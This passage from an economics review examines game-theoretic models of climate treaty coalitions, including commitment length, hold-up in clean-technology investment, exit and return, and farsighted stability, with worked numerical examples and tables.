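A short commitment needs more members because it covers only the years when the stock is still low and each unit emitted does less harm. If a country emits one unit a year for ever, each unit does about 59.5 of harm to every country on average, since most are emitted when the stock is well above 900. Dividing 367 by 59.5 gives 6.2, so seven members are needed. A unit emitted at the start, when the stock is 900, would do only about 44.8 of harm even if nobody cooperated afterwards, so nine members would be needed. Countries that will choose again also expect later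 coalitions to hold the stock down. By the model's equations, this lowers the harm to about 39 and raises the number needed to ten.

Nkuiya argues that the coalition is larger because short commitments increase the possible gain from cooperation, which gives countries more reason to ratify. This gain is the difference between how well countries do when all of them cooperate and when none do. Without cooperation, every country emits at the maximum whatever the length of the commitment. Full cooperation works better with short commitments because countries can adjust their emissions as the stock changes. Starting from a stock of 900, they would do best to emit nothing for about 98 years, until the stock had fallen to about 550, and then emit just enough to keep it there. If they had to choose one permanent rate, their best choice would be zero.

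The extra gain seems too small to explain three more members. By the model's equations, full cooperation is worth about 17,725 to each country if it can adjust at any time and 17,701 if it never can. Nkuiya describes a much steeper fall, but his formula for full cooperation is derived for a stock that starts below the level where it will settle, and 900 is above that level. In Rubio and Ulph's cases, coalitions were also smaller when the possible gain was greater. The number of members needed to make cutting worthwhile is a better explanation.

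The results come from simulations with particular functions and one main set of parameters, so Nkuiya does not claim that they are general. For finite commitments, he also approximates W with a quadratic and stops refining it once its coefficients change by no more than 5 per cent between rounds. The exact turning points of 4 and 61.2 years are therefore less certain than the overall decline. The approximation doesn't affect the infinite case, which does not depend on W.

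### Why seven, when the earlier model found two

Rubio and Casino used the same values of r, γ and ρ, and their countries also commit for ever, yet only two cooperate. Supanut reports that their simulation has ten countries instead of 20, but that is not the reason, because Rubio had found that at most two countries cooperate in the one-period game, however many there are.

One difference between the models is how countries benefit from emissions. In Nkuiya's model each unit is worth the same 367, so a coalition that is one member too small does not cut emissions at all. In Rubio and Casino's model benefits are quadratic and a country loses very little by giving up its first units, so a coalition of any size makes some cuts. If a member leaves, the others keep cutting, but somewhat less. The country that leaves therefore loses much less than it would in Nkuiya's model.

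The cap on emissions also matters, because outsiders in Nkuiya's model already emit as much as it allows and so cannot respond to the coalition by emitting more. If he removed the cap but kept the constant benefit of 367, outsiders would raise their emissions until they had replaced every unit the members cut, and no coalition that left any country out could achieve anything. With quadratic benefits, outsiders replace only part of the cut.

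Suppose Nkuiya's countries have quadratic benefits and no cap, but must still choose one permanent emissions rate. The game then has the same form as the earlier five-country example, in which a third member preferred to leave. The same equations show that at most two of the 20 countries stay together.

The constant rate also makes the coalition larger. Rubio and Casino's countries can change their emissions over time, but not their membership. If Nkuiya's countries could also vary their emissions, with the same benefits and cap, the stable size under an infinite commitment would fall from seven to four. Six members that must choose one rate forever do not cut, because the harm they would prevent is slightly too small on average. If they could vary their emissions, they would wait about 57 years for the stock to rise and then cut completely. A seventh country could therefore leave and still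 benefit from those cuts. In a coalition of five, a member would gain about 172 by staying and 221 by leaving. In a coalition of four, it would gain about 14 by staying and almost nothing by leaving.

So the seven-country coalition needs both the constant rate and the combination of constant benefits with a cap.

The cap also hides a possible disadvantage of short commitments. In de Zeeuw's pollution game, countries emitted more when they responded to the stock than when they followed fixed plans. Nkuiya mentions a similar result by Jennifer Reinganum and Nancy Stokey, who found that players use up a shared resource faster when their commitments are shorter. In his own model, countries that do not cooperate already emit the maximum, so a shorter commitment cannot make them emit more.

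### What happens after the first period

The coalition is largest at the start for every commitment length Nkuiya tests, because fewer members are needed as the stock grows, as in Rubio and Ulph's model. Countries leave one at a time when commitments are short, but when commitments are long, membership stays the same for the whole period and can then drop sharply. The table compares commitments of one year and 183 years. The one-year figures are approximate and come from the model's equations.

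| Year | Members if h = 1 | Members if h = 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 |
| 50 | 8 | 7 |
| 100 | 7 | 7 |
| 150 | 6 | 7 |
| 250 | 5 | 4 |
| 400 | 4 | 4 |

The coalition is larger under the short commitment for roughly the first 60 years, but larger under the long one between about years 130 and 170, because its seventh member cannot leave yet.

At most commitment lengths, the stock rises steadily towards its final level, but between about 182.6 and 194.8 years it rises at first and then falls slightly. At 183 years, for example, membership drops from seven to four after the first period, and four members are then only just enough to make cutting worthwhile. By the model's equations, each cuts its emissions by only about a fifth in the second period, and the stock reaches about 3,231. At that level, the same four members cut their emissions completely, and the stock falls back towards 3,200.

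### The best length for members and for the environment

Of the lengths Nkuiya tests, the shortest (0.1 years) gives the lowest emissions, whatever the stock at the start of the period. The length that gives members the largest gain is always longer.

For a coalition of a given size, a member's gain rises with the commitment length h, because the agreement lasts longer and covers years in which cuts are worth more. Eventually the harm per unit of emissions is high enough that the coalition needs one fewer member. One country then stays out, and the gain for the remaining members drops before rising again. Members therefore prefer a longer commitment than the one that would reduce emissions most, even though it may bring in fewer countries.

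This conflict depends on which gains are counted. Nkuiya's figures for members stay below about 800, which is consistent with counting only the gain from the agreement they are about to sign. Over the entire future, by the model's equations, a country can expect to gain about 11,000 from a series of very short agreements. Under a permanent agreement, the average country gains only about 5,600, with each member gaining 529 and each outsider 8,340. Before the lottery, every country would therefore prefer the very short agreements to the permanent one. Once the lottery has picked the members, they may want to bind themselves for longer, but Nkuiya takes h as given and leaves how to set it to later research.

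## Letting the coalition choose how long to bind itself

In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016), members choose how long their agreement will last after seeing who has joined, and countries also invest in clean technology. Together, these two changes can make the grand coalition stable, though neither does so alone.

Each country gets its energy from polluting fossil fuels and from clean capacity, such as wind farms, which takes until the next period to build. If no agreement is in force at the start of a period, all countries decide at the same time whether to join a new one. The members then choose how many periods it will last and how much each of them may emit in each period. Finally, all countries emit and invest in clean capacity. No country can join or leave while an agreement is in force, so membership stays fixed for as long as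 the members chose and becomes flexible again when the agreement ends.

A complete contract sets both the members' emissions and their investments. An incomplete contract sets only emissions and lets each member decide how much to invest. Real climate treaties are incomplete contracts. The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions, and under the Cancun agreement of 2010, which Harstad quotes, technology needs "must be nationally determined". One likely reason is that a government can hardly check everything another country spends on research.

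### The hold-up problem

Suppose an agreement with an incomplete contract is about to expire. In the next talks, the members will want to cut everyone's energy use by the same amount, because they all value energy equally. A member that has just built an extra wind farm needs less fossil fuel to reach the resulting level of energy use, so the others ask it to accept a lower emissions cap. It has paid for the wind farm but cannot use any more energy than before, so it gains only its share of the benefit from lower emissions.

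Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which people invest too little when they expect to lose much of the return in later bargaining. Harstad cites a 2008 *New York Times* report in which leaders seeking concessions on emissions argued that countries like Denmark had an advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

In the last period of any agreement, members therefore invest only as much as they would without a treaty. With ten members, that is a tenth of what would be best for them jointly. In earlier periods, the next period's caps are already set, so a member that adds clean capacity can use more energy. The coalition can then get the investment it wants by setting tight enough caps.

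(Short agreements can do even more harm if each extra unit of pollution is worse than the last. Countries that expect a treaty to limit pollution then see less need to invest. As the Belfer Center's *Designing Climate Treaties* explains, they can end up worse off than with no treaty at all.)

### When one of ten countries stays away

In Harstad's one-period game with ten countries, each got 40.5 in the grand coalition but could get 72 by staying out while the other nine kept cooperating. Those payoffs were in units of c²/b, where c was the harm from a unit of emissions and b measured the cost of cutting emissions. The same payoffs apply here in each period if c now stands for all the present and future harm that a unit does to one country.

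Clean capacity adds a second problem of the same form. Let κ measure how quickly the cost of capacity rises as a country builds more, after allowing for the capacity that survives into later periods. The payoffs from investment are the same as before, with κ in place of b, but they arrive one period later. They are therefore δ/χ times as large, where

χ = κ/b.

A low χ means that clean technology is cheap compared with using less energy. With δ = 0.9 and χ = 1, investment adds 90 per cent to each payoff if the members invest the amount that is jointly best for them.

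| Situation of one country | Gain from lower energy use | Gain from clean capacity | Total per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| It joins, and all ten sign a permanent agreement | 40.5 | 36.45 | 76.95 |
| It stays out, and the other nine sign for one period | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| It stays out, and the other nine sign a permanent agreement | 72 | 64.8 | 136.8 |

If the nine sign for only one period, they invest no more than they would without a treaty. The absent country still benefits from their lower energy use, but it loses the benefit of their investment. It gets 72 instead of 76.95, so it prefers to join.

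The nine must also be willing to sign for only one period. Each of them loses 28.8 in investment gains by doing so. But they expect the tenth country to join next time, which would give each of them 76.95 a period instead of the 60.8 they would get from a permanent agreement among nine. The difference, repeated in every later period, has a present value of about 145, which is more than the loss, so they choose the one-period agreement.

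When all ten countries join, they have nobody to wait for. An expiry date would only bring a period of weak investment, so they sign a permanent agreement. The prospect of the hold-up problem keeps every country in, even though the problem never occurs.

The nine countries sign a short agreement because it is their best choice, provided they are right about the tenth. This makes the threat more believable than that of a minimum participation clause, which the remaining countries would rather waive.

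### Two limits on the size of the coalition

Let m be the number of countries that everyone expects to join. A member stays if its payoff is at least what it would get by missing one period:

(1 + δ/χ)·(m − 1)²/2 ≥ (m − 1)(m − 2).

Without the term δ/χ, this is the old condition that limited the coalition to three. With it, the condition becomes

m ≤ 3 + 2δ/(χ − δ).

If χ is no greater than δ, investment matters so much that the condition holds for a coalition of any size.

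The second limit comes from the willingness to wait. If one country is missing, each of the other m − 1 loses (δ/χ)·(m − 2)²/2 by signing for one period. Getting the missing country back then brings each of them (1 + δ/χ)·(2m − 3)/2 in every later period. The loss grows with the square of the coalition's size and the gain only in proportion to it, so a very large coalition will not wait for one country. Waiting is worthwhile if

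m ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − √((χ + δ)/(χ + 1))).

If m exceeds this limit, the others sign a permanent agreement without the missing country. That country then benefits from their investment as well, and the coalition can have at most three members. A coalition of more than three must therefore satisfy both limits. The table shows them for δ = 0.9.

| χ | Limit from the decision to join | Limit from the willingness to wait | Largest coalition |
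|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | 24.5 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 39.5 | 39 |
| 1 | 21 | 40.5 | 21 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 60.5 | 4 |

When χ is 0.2, clean technology is so useful that a period of weak investment causes large losses. Suppose everyone expects 25 countries to join and one stays away. Each of the other 24 would lose about 1,190 by signing for one period and gain about 1,163 from the missing country's return, so they go ahead without it. If 24 members are expected and one stays away, each of the others would lose 1,089 and gain about 1,114, so they sign for one period and wait for it to return. When χ is 2, the members lose little by waiting, but their weak investment harms the absent country too little to bring it back.

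The grand coalition is possible if the total number of countries, n, is within both limits. With δ = 0.9, all of ten countries can join at any χ up to about 1.16, and all of 30 can join if χ is between about 0.48 and 0.97. Forty countries cannot all join at any χ. Larger groups need more patience, because δ must be at least

(n − 2)(n − 3)/[n(n − 1)].

For 195 countries, this is about 0.98. If a period lasts five years, that means a discount rate of about 0.4 per cent a year, compared with about 2.1 per cent when δ is 0.9.

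The limits show how large a coalition can be, but smaller ones are also stable. If the ten countries expect only five particular countries to join, each of those five gets 15.2 a period as a member and 12 by staying away for a period, so it joins. The other five get 38 each. If one of them joined, the six members would sign a permanent agreement and the newcomer would get only 23.75, so it stays out. It faces no penalty for staying out because the members don't expect it to join. Harstad's lecture notes *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* suggest that countries might reach the largest coalition by announcing a target for its size, but the model does not explain why everyone would believe the announcement.

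### Why the contract must be incomplete and its length open

Under a complete contract, the nine would also sign for one period and wait, but their agreement would specify how much they must invest. The absent country would then get 136.8 instead of 72. Investment would multiply the payoffs from joining and from staying out by the same factor, 1.9, so it would not change which payoff is larger, and the limit of three would return.

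Fixing the length of the agreement in advance has the same effect. If every agreement lasts five periods, investment is weak in the fifth whether or not the tenth country joins. Staying out no longer brings the weak investment forward, and again both payoffs change by the same factor. Members must therefore be free to choose the length after they know who has joined. Other concerns have mattered more in practice. Harstad reports that the parties to the Kyoto Protocol chose eight years for its second period so that it would end when the commitments under the Paris Agreement were due to begin.

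So countries can do better when their treaty cannot regulate investment. But if one country stays out, the other nine would each gain 28.8 by writing investment rules into their one-period agreement. If they can do this cheaply, staying out becomes attractive again. According to Harstad's notes, the threat remains credible if measuring and checking investment costs each member at least 28.8 every time. It also remains credible if a measuring system would be permanent once built. The nine would then refuse to build it, because complete contracts would limit all later coalitions to three countries.

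However, being able to regulate some investment can help. With χ = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the limit was 24 because larger coalitions would not wait. If the treaty can cover 40 per cent of clean investments, a coalition loses less by waiting, and the limit rises to 39 by the formulas in the notes.

The agreement does not have to be permanent. Permanence is the least realistic part of the argument, since nobody knows what the right level of emissions will be in a century. If countries can bind themselves only for some maximum number of periods, they sign for the maximum, invest too little in the agreement's last period and then sign again. In the ten-country example, all ten still join if the maximum is at least six periods. With a maximum of five, a member's average payoff falls to about 71.1 a period, less than the 72 it could get by staying out.

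The Belfer Center piece recommends another solution, keeping the caps indefinitely unless all the signatories agree to change them. Countries could then respond to new information, and no expiry date would discourage investment.

### The same coalition at every stock

Each unit of pollution in this model does the same harm, however much there already is. A higher stock makes a country worse off by the same amount whether it joins or stays out, so the stock does not affect whether it joins. The clean capacity that countries have already built does not affect this decision either. Membership therefore does not shrink as pollution accumulates, whereas in Rubio and Ulph's infinite-horizon model it does.

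This also helps the nine predict what will happen after a period of waiting. The stock will be higher, but the same ten countries will still want to join. If harm per unit rose with the stock, that would no longer be certain, and the two limits would not hold in this simple form.

Battaglini and Harstad also assume that countries ignore past behaviour that has no effect on present payoffs. However often the tenth country has stayed away, the nine expect it to join next time. If it could convince them that it would never join, they would sign a permanent agreement, and it would get 136.8 a period instead of 76.95. Staying away until then would lose it only 4.95 a period. With δ = 0.9, holding out would be worthwhile even if the nine took 24 periods to be convinced. The large coalition therefore depends on the assumption that the nine ignore the tenth country's past absences.

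If countries do respond to the past, patient ones can sustain a coalition of any size, even with complete contracts, by threatening to form a worse coalition after someone stays out. Harstad's notes show that when the threat is simply a worse coalition that lasts for good, and the original coalition has more than four members, all the countries would at some point be better off abandoning the punishment and returning to the original agreement. Waiting for one period does not have this problem. *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model* (Kováč and Schmidt, 2019) obtains large coalitions from the cost of delay alone, so weak investment is not the only cost that could deter countries from staying out.

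### Clean technology that arrives quickly

The hold-up problem arises because countries must invest before they know their next caps. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, which responds to an earlier paper with the same main title, add a second technology that a country can build after the talks and use before that period's emissions. Members already know their caps when they build it, so they do not underinvest in it, even under a one-period agreement. If it is cheap enough, they rely mainly on it, and a short agreement does little harm to a country that stays out.

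In the ten-country example, Eichner and Kollenbach's formulas imply that at most four countries join if the quick technology costs the same as the slow one, and at most three if it costs less than about 65 per cent as much. The grand coalition of ten already fails once the quick technology costs less than about seven times as much as the slow one. The tenth country's payoff was only 4.95 higher if it joined, so a little extra investment by the other nine is enough to make staying out more attractive.

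The effect can reverse when the slow technology is very cheap. At χ = 0.2, the limit was 24 because members were unwilling to wait. A quick technology that costs five times as much as the slow one makes waiting easier and raises the limit to 28. If the two cost the same, the limit falls to seven, because a short agreement then does too little harm to a country that stays out. Eichner and Kollenbach prove that, on balance, a cheaper quick technology narrows the conditions under which any given large coalition is stable.

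They take a period to be five or ten years and cite estimates that solar and onshore wind projects take less than two years to build, large hydroelectric plants five to ten, and offshore wind farms four to 13. In 2019, solar power cost about $57 per megawatt-hour and onshore wind $50, compared with $89 for offshore wind. These figures suggest that the quicker technologies are also cheaper, which would work against large coalitions. But this evidence is inconclusive, because the limits depend on how fast costs rise as a country builds more, and an average price does not measure that. If new caps took effect within a few months of being agreed, even a solar farm would take too long to build, and countries would again have to invest before they knew their caps.

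## Leaving for good, or leaving and coming back

In Battaglini and Harstad's model, a country that stays away can join at the next talks, and the others plan on its return. They could also refuse to take it back, or stop cooperating altogether. The possible size of a coalition depends more on which of these responses the members expect than on whether they have the right to leave.

### Three reactions to the same exit

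Suppose the countries in Harstad's one-period game repeat it forever, with discount factor δ. In units of c²/b, each member of a coalition of m countries gains (m − 1)²/2 per period, while a country that leaves openly while the others carry on gains (m − 1)(m − 2).

If a member leaves and returns in the next period, its choice affects only one period. It compares the same two payoffs as before, so the limit is still three members. If the others shut it out for good but continue among themselves, it gets the outsider's payoff in every period instead of the member's. Adding up the periods multiplies both payoffs by 1/(1 − δ), so the larger one stays larger and the limit is still three.

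Harstad also works out what happens if all cooperation ends. The countries agree that if any of them fails to abate as promised, nobody will abate again. The others notice only after the period is over, so they still abate as a coalition of m. The leaver therefore gains (m − 1)² once and nothing afterwards. Staying brings (m − 1)²/2 in every period, which has a present value of (m − 1)²/[2(1 − δ)]. Staying is at least as good if

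δ ≥ 1/2.

The condition no longer depends on the coalition's size, so a coalition of any size can last. The table shows the payoffs for one of ten countries when δ is 0.9.

| What the country does and what follows | Payoff per period | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| It stays | 40.5 | 405 |
| It leaves for one period and returns | 72, then 40.5 | 436.5 |
| It leaves, and the other nine shut it out but continue | 72 | 720 |
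| It leaves, and all cooperation ends a period later | 81, then 0 | 81 |

Exclusion is no punishment here, because the country does better if the others never take it back.

The collapse doesn't have to be permanent to keep a country in. With δ at 0.9, two periods without cooperation are enough, because three periods of membership are worth about 110 and leaving brings 81. One period is too short, since two periods of membership are worth only about 77. Harstad also allows for the possibility that the other countries don't notice when one leaves. If the collapse is permanent, an 11 per cent chance of detection is enough to prevent leaving.

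Less patient countries can still sustain a weaker treaty. By Harstad's formula, each member can credibly promise a share 2δ of the abatement that is best for the coalition if δ is below 1/2. When δ is 0.4, members can promise 80 per cent of that abatement and still obtain 96 per cent of the possible gain.

All of this assumes the collapse is credible. It is subgame perfect, because no country gains by abating alone. But the ten countries would each give up 40.5 a period, and all could gain by agreeing to start again. The same doubt applies to the gamma assumption, under which an exit also leaves the others acting alone.

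### When it matters whether a country can return

The right to return did not change the limit of three because every period was the same. When pollution accumulates, the other countries may be able to manage without a country now but need it later.

Suppose three countries can each abate one unit per period at a cost of 10. Pollution starts high, so each unit abated is worth 8 to every country in the first period. By the second period the stock has fallen, and a unit is worth only 4.5 to each. We take this fall as given and ignore discounting. Abatement is worthwhile for a coalition of two in the first period, but only for a coalition of all three in the second.

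| What one country does | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays | 14 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| It leaves and returns | 16 | 3.5 | 19.5 |
| It leaves for good | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The coalition of three holds if a country that leaves can't return, but not if it can. When pollution becomes more harmful over time, however, being shut out can help the country that left. For example, if a unit is worth 4.5 in the first period and 8 in the second, a country that left at the start would get 14 in the second period if it returned and 16 if the others shut it out.

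Laukkanen and Pavlova (2017), in *International environmental cooperation and dynamic stock effects*, study this question with an infinite horizon. Their countries have quadratic benefits from emissions and quadratic damage from the stock, and they follow feedback rules. As before, M(m, z) and O(m − 1, z) are the payoffs to a member and an outsider when membership is fixed. Suppose a member leaves, gets u in the current period, and leaves behind a stock of z₁. There are then two versions of internal stability:

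- Return test: M(m, z) ≥ u + δ·M(m, z₁). The leaver is a member again from the next period.
- Exclusion test: M(m, z) ≥ u + δ·O(m − 1, z₁). The leaver stays outside for good.

The return test uses the one-shot deviation principle, a standard result for games with discounting. If a player can't gain by departing from its strategy once and then going back to it, it can't gain by any other departure. So if no member would gain by leaving for one period, whatever the stock, none would gain by leaving for longer.

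The principle works only if M describes what will happen after the country returns. Laukkanen and Pavlova calculate M as if the coalition would keep m members forever, even though the stable size may change with the stock. They also assume that countries emit during the absence as if the smaller coalition were permanent.

The exclusion test is the usual fixed-membership test applied at the current stock, because its right-hand side, O(m − 1, z), is the value of leaving now and never returning.

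To compare the tests, let L(z) = M(m, z) − O(m − 1, z), the advantage of staying for good over leaving for good. A coalition passes the exclusion test if L(z) ≥ 0, and the return test if

L(z) − δ·L(z₁) ≥ 0.

If this advantage did not depend on the stock, L(z₁) would equal L(z) and a coalition would pass either both tests or neither, as in the repeated game. But suppose staying is worth 100 more than leaving for good at today's stock, and 102 more at the higher stock that an exit would leave behind. With δ at 0.99, a member would lose 100 by leaving for good but gain about 1 by leaving for a single period. When countries are patient, even a small effect of the stock can therefore make a coalition pass one test and fail the other.

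Laukkanen and Pavlova report that only two countries cooperate in the long run if a leaver can return, but possibly many if it can't, provided that pollution does enough damage. Their paper is an unfinished draft, and its table of results matches its text only if two column headings are swapped. Rubio and Casino in effect applied the exclusion test at the initial stock, with the same kind of payoffs, but found a limit of two countries. Also, at the settings for which the draft reports large coalitions, its equations would require members to remove pollution instead of emitting it, which the model does not allow.

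### Choosing the date of departure

In the models so far, a country decides only whether to leave. In *Why and when coalitions split?*, Boucekkine, Camacho and colleagues (2022) let one member choose when to leave, knowing it can't return. They treat the rest of the coalition as a single player, so the game has only two players.

A player that emits x gains ax − x²/2 and suffers damage of bz²/2 from the stock z. A player with a higher a produces more from the same emissions, so one can think of a as its productivity. While the coalition lasts, the potential leaver receives a fixed share s of the joint payoff. The share reflects factors such as history, population and political power, and the players can't renegotiate it.

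After an exit, each player follows its own best feedback rule, which gives the leaver a present value of U(z). Before the exit, the players choose the emissions that maximise their joint payoff, as if the coalition would last for ever. Let w(z) be that joint payoff per unit of time, and g(z) the stock's growth rate under their joint plan.

The leaver then picks the date that gives it the largest total from the two stages. At that date,

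s·w(z) = r·U(z) − U′(z)·g(z).

The left side is what the country receives by staying a moment longer, and the right side is what it loses by delaying its exit. It loses r·U(z) by waiting for its outside payoff and −U′(z)·g(z) because that payoff shrinks as pollution grows. (If U is negative, waiting for it is a benefit.) The country stays while the left side is larger and leaves when the two sides become equal. Solving the equation, which is quadratic in z, gives the pollution stock at which the country leaves, and the date depends on how quickly pollution reaches that stock.

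This example uses a discount rate of 4 per cent, natural decay of 1 per cent a year, b = 0.0004 and an initial stock of zero. Under permanent cooperation, the stock would rise towards about 47.6. The table gives the year in which the country leaves, calculated from the model's equations. The two productivities always add up to 2.

| Share of the joint payoff | Leaver less productive (0.8 against 1.2) | Equally productive | Leaver more productive (1.2 against 0.8) |
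|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | never | 110 | 4 |
| 80% | never | 76 | 23 |
| 90% | never | 68 | 31 |

A more productive country leaves sooner because it can earn more alone, while a less productive one stays because it shares in what its partner produces. If both countries were equally productive and had equal shares, neither would ever leave.

A larger share of the joint payoff can make a country leave earlier or later, depending on the players' productivity. When they are equally productive, a country with a larger share leaves earlier, because damage from the growing stock makes the joint payoff negative after about 52 years, and a country entitled to 80 per cent of the gains must then bear 80 per cent of the losses. A more productive country leaves while the joint payoff is still positive, so a larger share gives it a reason to stay longer.

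Boucekkine and his co-authors prove that a country leaves after a finite time only if its share of the joint payoff is more than half. They conclude that the countries that leave are those that used to benefit most from the coalition. A highly productive country may need much more than half to join. If pollution does very little damage, a country twice as productive as its partner produces 80 per cent of the joint payoff by itself, so it won't accept less.

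They suggest preventing exits with a penalty for leaving that rises with the country's share, or with a cap on that share. By their analysis, the cap produces a permanent coalition only if pollution is already high when the coalition begins. Otherwise the country may not join.

A weakness of the model is that only one player can leave. In the equal-productivity example, the country leaves only if its share is above about 67 per cent, which gives its partner less than a third. With 30 per cent, the partner's payoff has a present value of about 3.8, compared with 5.4 if it had refused to cooperate from the start, so it would never have joined. But if the leaver is more productive and has a 70 per cent share, its partner does slightly better by cooperating for four years than by refusing.

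The rule about shares is also hard to apply to large treaties. Boucekkine and his co-authors cite Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol as an example of the exits they want to explain, but Canada is unlikely to have received more than half of the parties' combined gains.

The players also fail to anticipate the exit when they choose their emissions, which makes the plan time-inconsistent. *How Do Coalitions Break Down?*, a Rennes School of Business summary of a later article by the same economists, reports that players who foresee the exit from the start face a similar decision about when to leave. The main advice about shares is the same.

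The remaining members' reaction can change the exit date considerably. In *Optimal coalition splitting with heterogenous strategies* (2023), Boucekkine and his co-authors assume that these members keep to the emissions rule they agreed on with the leaver. They argue that the remaining parties to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement did this, since they did not change their targets after an exit. The leaver then benefits from its former partner's restraint. In the equal-productivity example, a country with an 80 per cent share would leave after about 39 years instead of 76 if it expected its partner to keep to the rule.

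## When an exit reopens the negotiations

In the models where a country leaves for good or leaves and returns, the response to an exit was fixed in advance. In practice, the remaining members would choose their response after seeing who had left, and a country thinking of leaving would try to predict it.

### One exit leads to another

Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, assume that before a country leaves or joins, it works out which other countries will leave or join as a result. A coalition has farsighted stability if no country gains by such a move once all the reactions have run their course. (Benchekroun and Martin-Herran (2015) point out that foresight has another meaning in pollution games. The farsighted players in Wu and colleagues' model, for example, were those who took the stock of pollution into account.)

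In Harstad's one-period game with ten countries, for example, a coalition of three is stable but a coalition of four is not, so five is the smallest coalition in which foresight makes a difference.

Each of the five members gets 8. If one left and the other four stayed together, it would get 12. But another member would then leave, and the first would face a coalition of three and get 6. So no member leaves, and five is a stable size. The calculation continues in the table.

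| Size of coalition | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving if nobody reacts | Size at which exits stop | Payoff from leaving after all exits | What a member does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | leaves |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 6 | stays |
| 6 | 12.5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | leaves |
| 7 | 18 | 30 | 5 | 20 | leaves |
| 8 | 24.5 | 42 | 5 | 20 | stays |
| 9 | 32 | 56 | 8 | 56 | leaves |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 | 8 | 56 | leaves |

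A coalition of eight lasts even though a member could raise its payoff from 24.5 to 42 by leaving if the others did not respond. With eight members, the ten countries obtain about 76 per cent of the gain from full cooperation, compared with 12 per cent when only three are members.

The grand coalition of ten fails because exits would stop with eight members left, and a coalition of eight is still large enough to be worth free riding on. If there were 12 countries, all of them would stay, because a leaver would again end up facing eight members and getting 56, but would get 60.5 by staying. So whether everyone stays can depend on how many countries there are.

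Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis find that farsighted agreements can be much larger than those in some earlier models, but are not always efficient. For example, if three outsiders joined the coalition of five together, each would get 24.5 instead of 20, and every other country would gain too. But one outsider joining alone would create a coalition of six, which isn't stable. In a related article, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2015) let groups of countries join or leave together, which makes the move from five to eight possible.

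### When the others take time to notice

In the one-period game, the whole chain of exits takes place before anyone emits. *Dynamic effects on the stability of international environmental agreements* (de Zeeuw, 2008) combines farsighted countries with a stock of pollution and emissions that adjust over time. Both large and small coalitions can still be stable, but only if the costs of emissions are unimportant relative to the costs of abatement. A later review, *Dynamic Games of International Pollution Control* (de Zeeuw, 2018), explains that the one-period result no longer holds if it takes time to detect a deviation and climate damage is relatively important.

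Delay helps the leaver because it benefits from the full coalition's cuts until the others notice. The earlier five-country example, in which each extra unit of pollution did more harm than the last, suggests why the size of the damage matters. Suppose the countries repeat that game every period. (It has no stock, so it can illustrate only part of de Zeeuw's result.)

When countries are farsighted, the stable coalition sizes in this example are two and four. A member of a coalition of four gets 39.41. If it left and the other three stayed together, it would get 39.75. But one of those three would also leave, so the first country to leave would get only 38.97.

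Now suppose the others take one period to notice an exit. The leaver gets 40.22 in that period and 38.97 in each later one. Compared with staying, it gains about 0.81 once and then loses about 0.43 per period, so it stays if the discount factor δ is at least 0.65. If pollution does ten times as much harm, the stable sizes are the same, but the leaver gains about 14 once and then loses about 3 per period, so it stays only if δ is at least 0.82. Members make much deeper cuts when pollution is more harmful, so a country saves more by stopping its cuts before the others react.

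### Putting off the talks

In Kováč and Schmidt's model, the remaining members respond to an absence by suspending the talks. In each period, countries first decide whether to join the coalition, and those that joined then decide whether to sign a permanent agreement. If all members sign, the agreement takes effect and the negotiations end. If any member refuses, the coalition dissolves, no country cooperates in that period, and the talks start again in the next.

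Their standard example has the same payoffs as Harstad's game, measured relative to having no treaty. Suppose everyone expects all ten countries to join, but only nine do. With δ at 0.9, each of the nine would get 32 a period by signing without the tenth, which has a present value of 320. If they wait one period and then sign with all ten, each gets 0.9·405 = 364.5, so they wait. Nobody abates in the meantime, so the absent country's payoff falls from 405 to 364.5, and it does better to join at once.

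In general, a coalition of m can form if its members would refuse to sign with one country missing, that is, if

M(m − 1) < δ·M(m).

With these payoffs, the condition becomes

m < 1 + 1/(1 − √δ).

At a δ of 0.9, the coalition can have up to 20 members. A coalition of 195 countries needs a δ of about 0.99, because one missing country makes so little difference to the others that they will accept only a very small loss from delay.

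This calculation assumes that everyone knows which countries will join in the next round. Any coalition of two to ten members can then form, depending on what the countries expect. If they expect eight particular countries to join, seven of them will wait for the eighth, but the eight will not wait for a ninth. Kováč and Schmidt call such expectations self-fulfilling.

The possible outcomes are fewer if a lottery picks the members in every round. Suppose that it picks nine of the ten countries. A member gets 32 a period by signing. If it uses its veto, it has a nine-in-ten chance of being a member next time and a one-in-ten chance of being the outsider, which gets 72. The average is 36, or 32.4 after discounting for the delay. This is slightly more than 32, so it vetoes the agreement. Members of smaller coalitions have an even stronger reason to try again, and the only agreement that countries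 will sign is one that includes all ten. (There is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever signs.)

Less patient countries would rather accept a smaller agreement now than lose a period waiting for a larger one. Six, seven or eight countries sign when δ is 0.6.

### Short agreements while waiting

While waiting for a tenth country, nine countries could sign an agreement for just one period. If all nine did so, the absent country would get 72 in that period and have good reason to stay away. Battaglini and Harstad answered that short agreements are harmful because investment is weak under them, but Kováč and Schmidt's model has no investment.

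They instead let members withdraw before signing the short agreement. Since this agreement lasts only one period, each member faces the same choice as in the one-period game, and members withdraw until three remain. The absent country therefore gets only 6 while it waits, which isn't enough to keep it out of an agreement that would give it 40.5 in every period.

The option even helps the grand coalition form. A country that vetoes the permanent agreement can hope to get 6 during the delay instead of nothing, so the nine are more willing to wait. All ten can sign if δ is above about 0.75, whereas without short agreements it must be above 0.79. However, the option also creates an equilibrium in which three countries sign a new short agreement every period and no larger one ever forms.

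The result depends on the right to withdraw. If the nine had to stay together for the short agreement, at most three countries would ever sign a permanent one. Kováč and Schmidt defend assuming this right by arguing that international law leaves countries free to choose whether to participate in treaties. They acknowledge that their results are sensitive to such details and suggest that real negotiations may be too.

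### Beliefs about the next round

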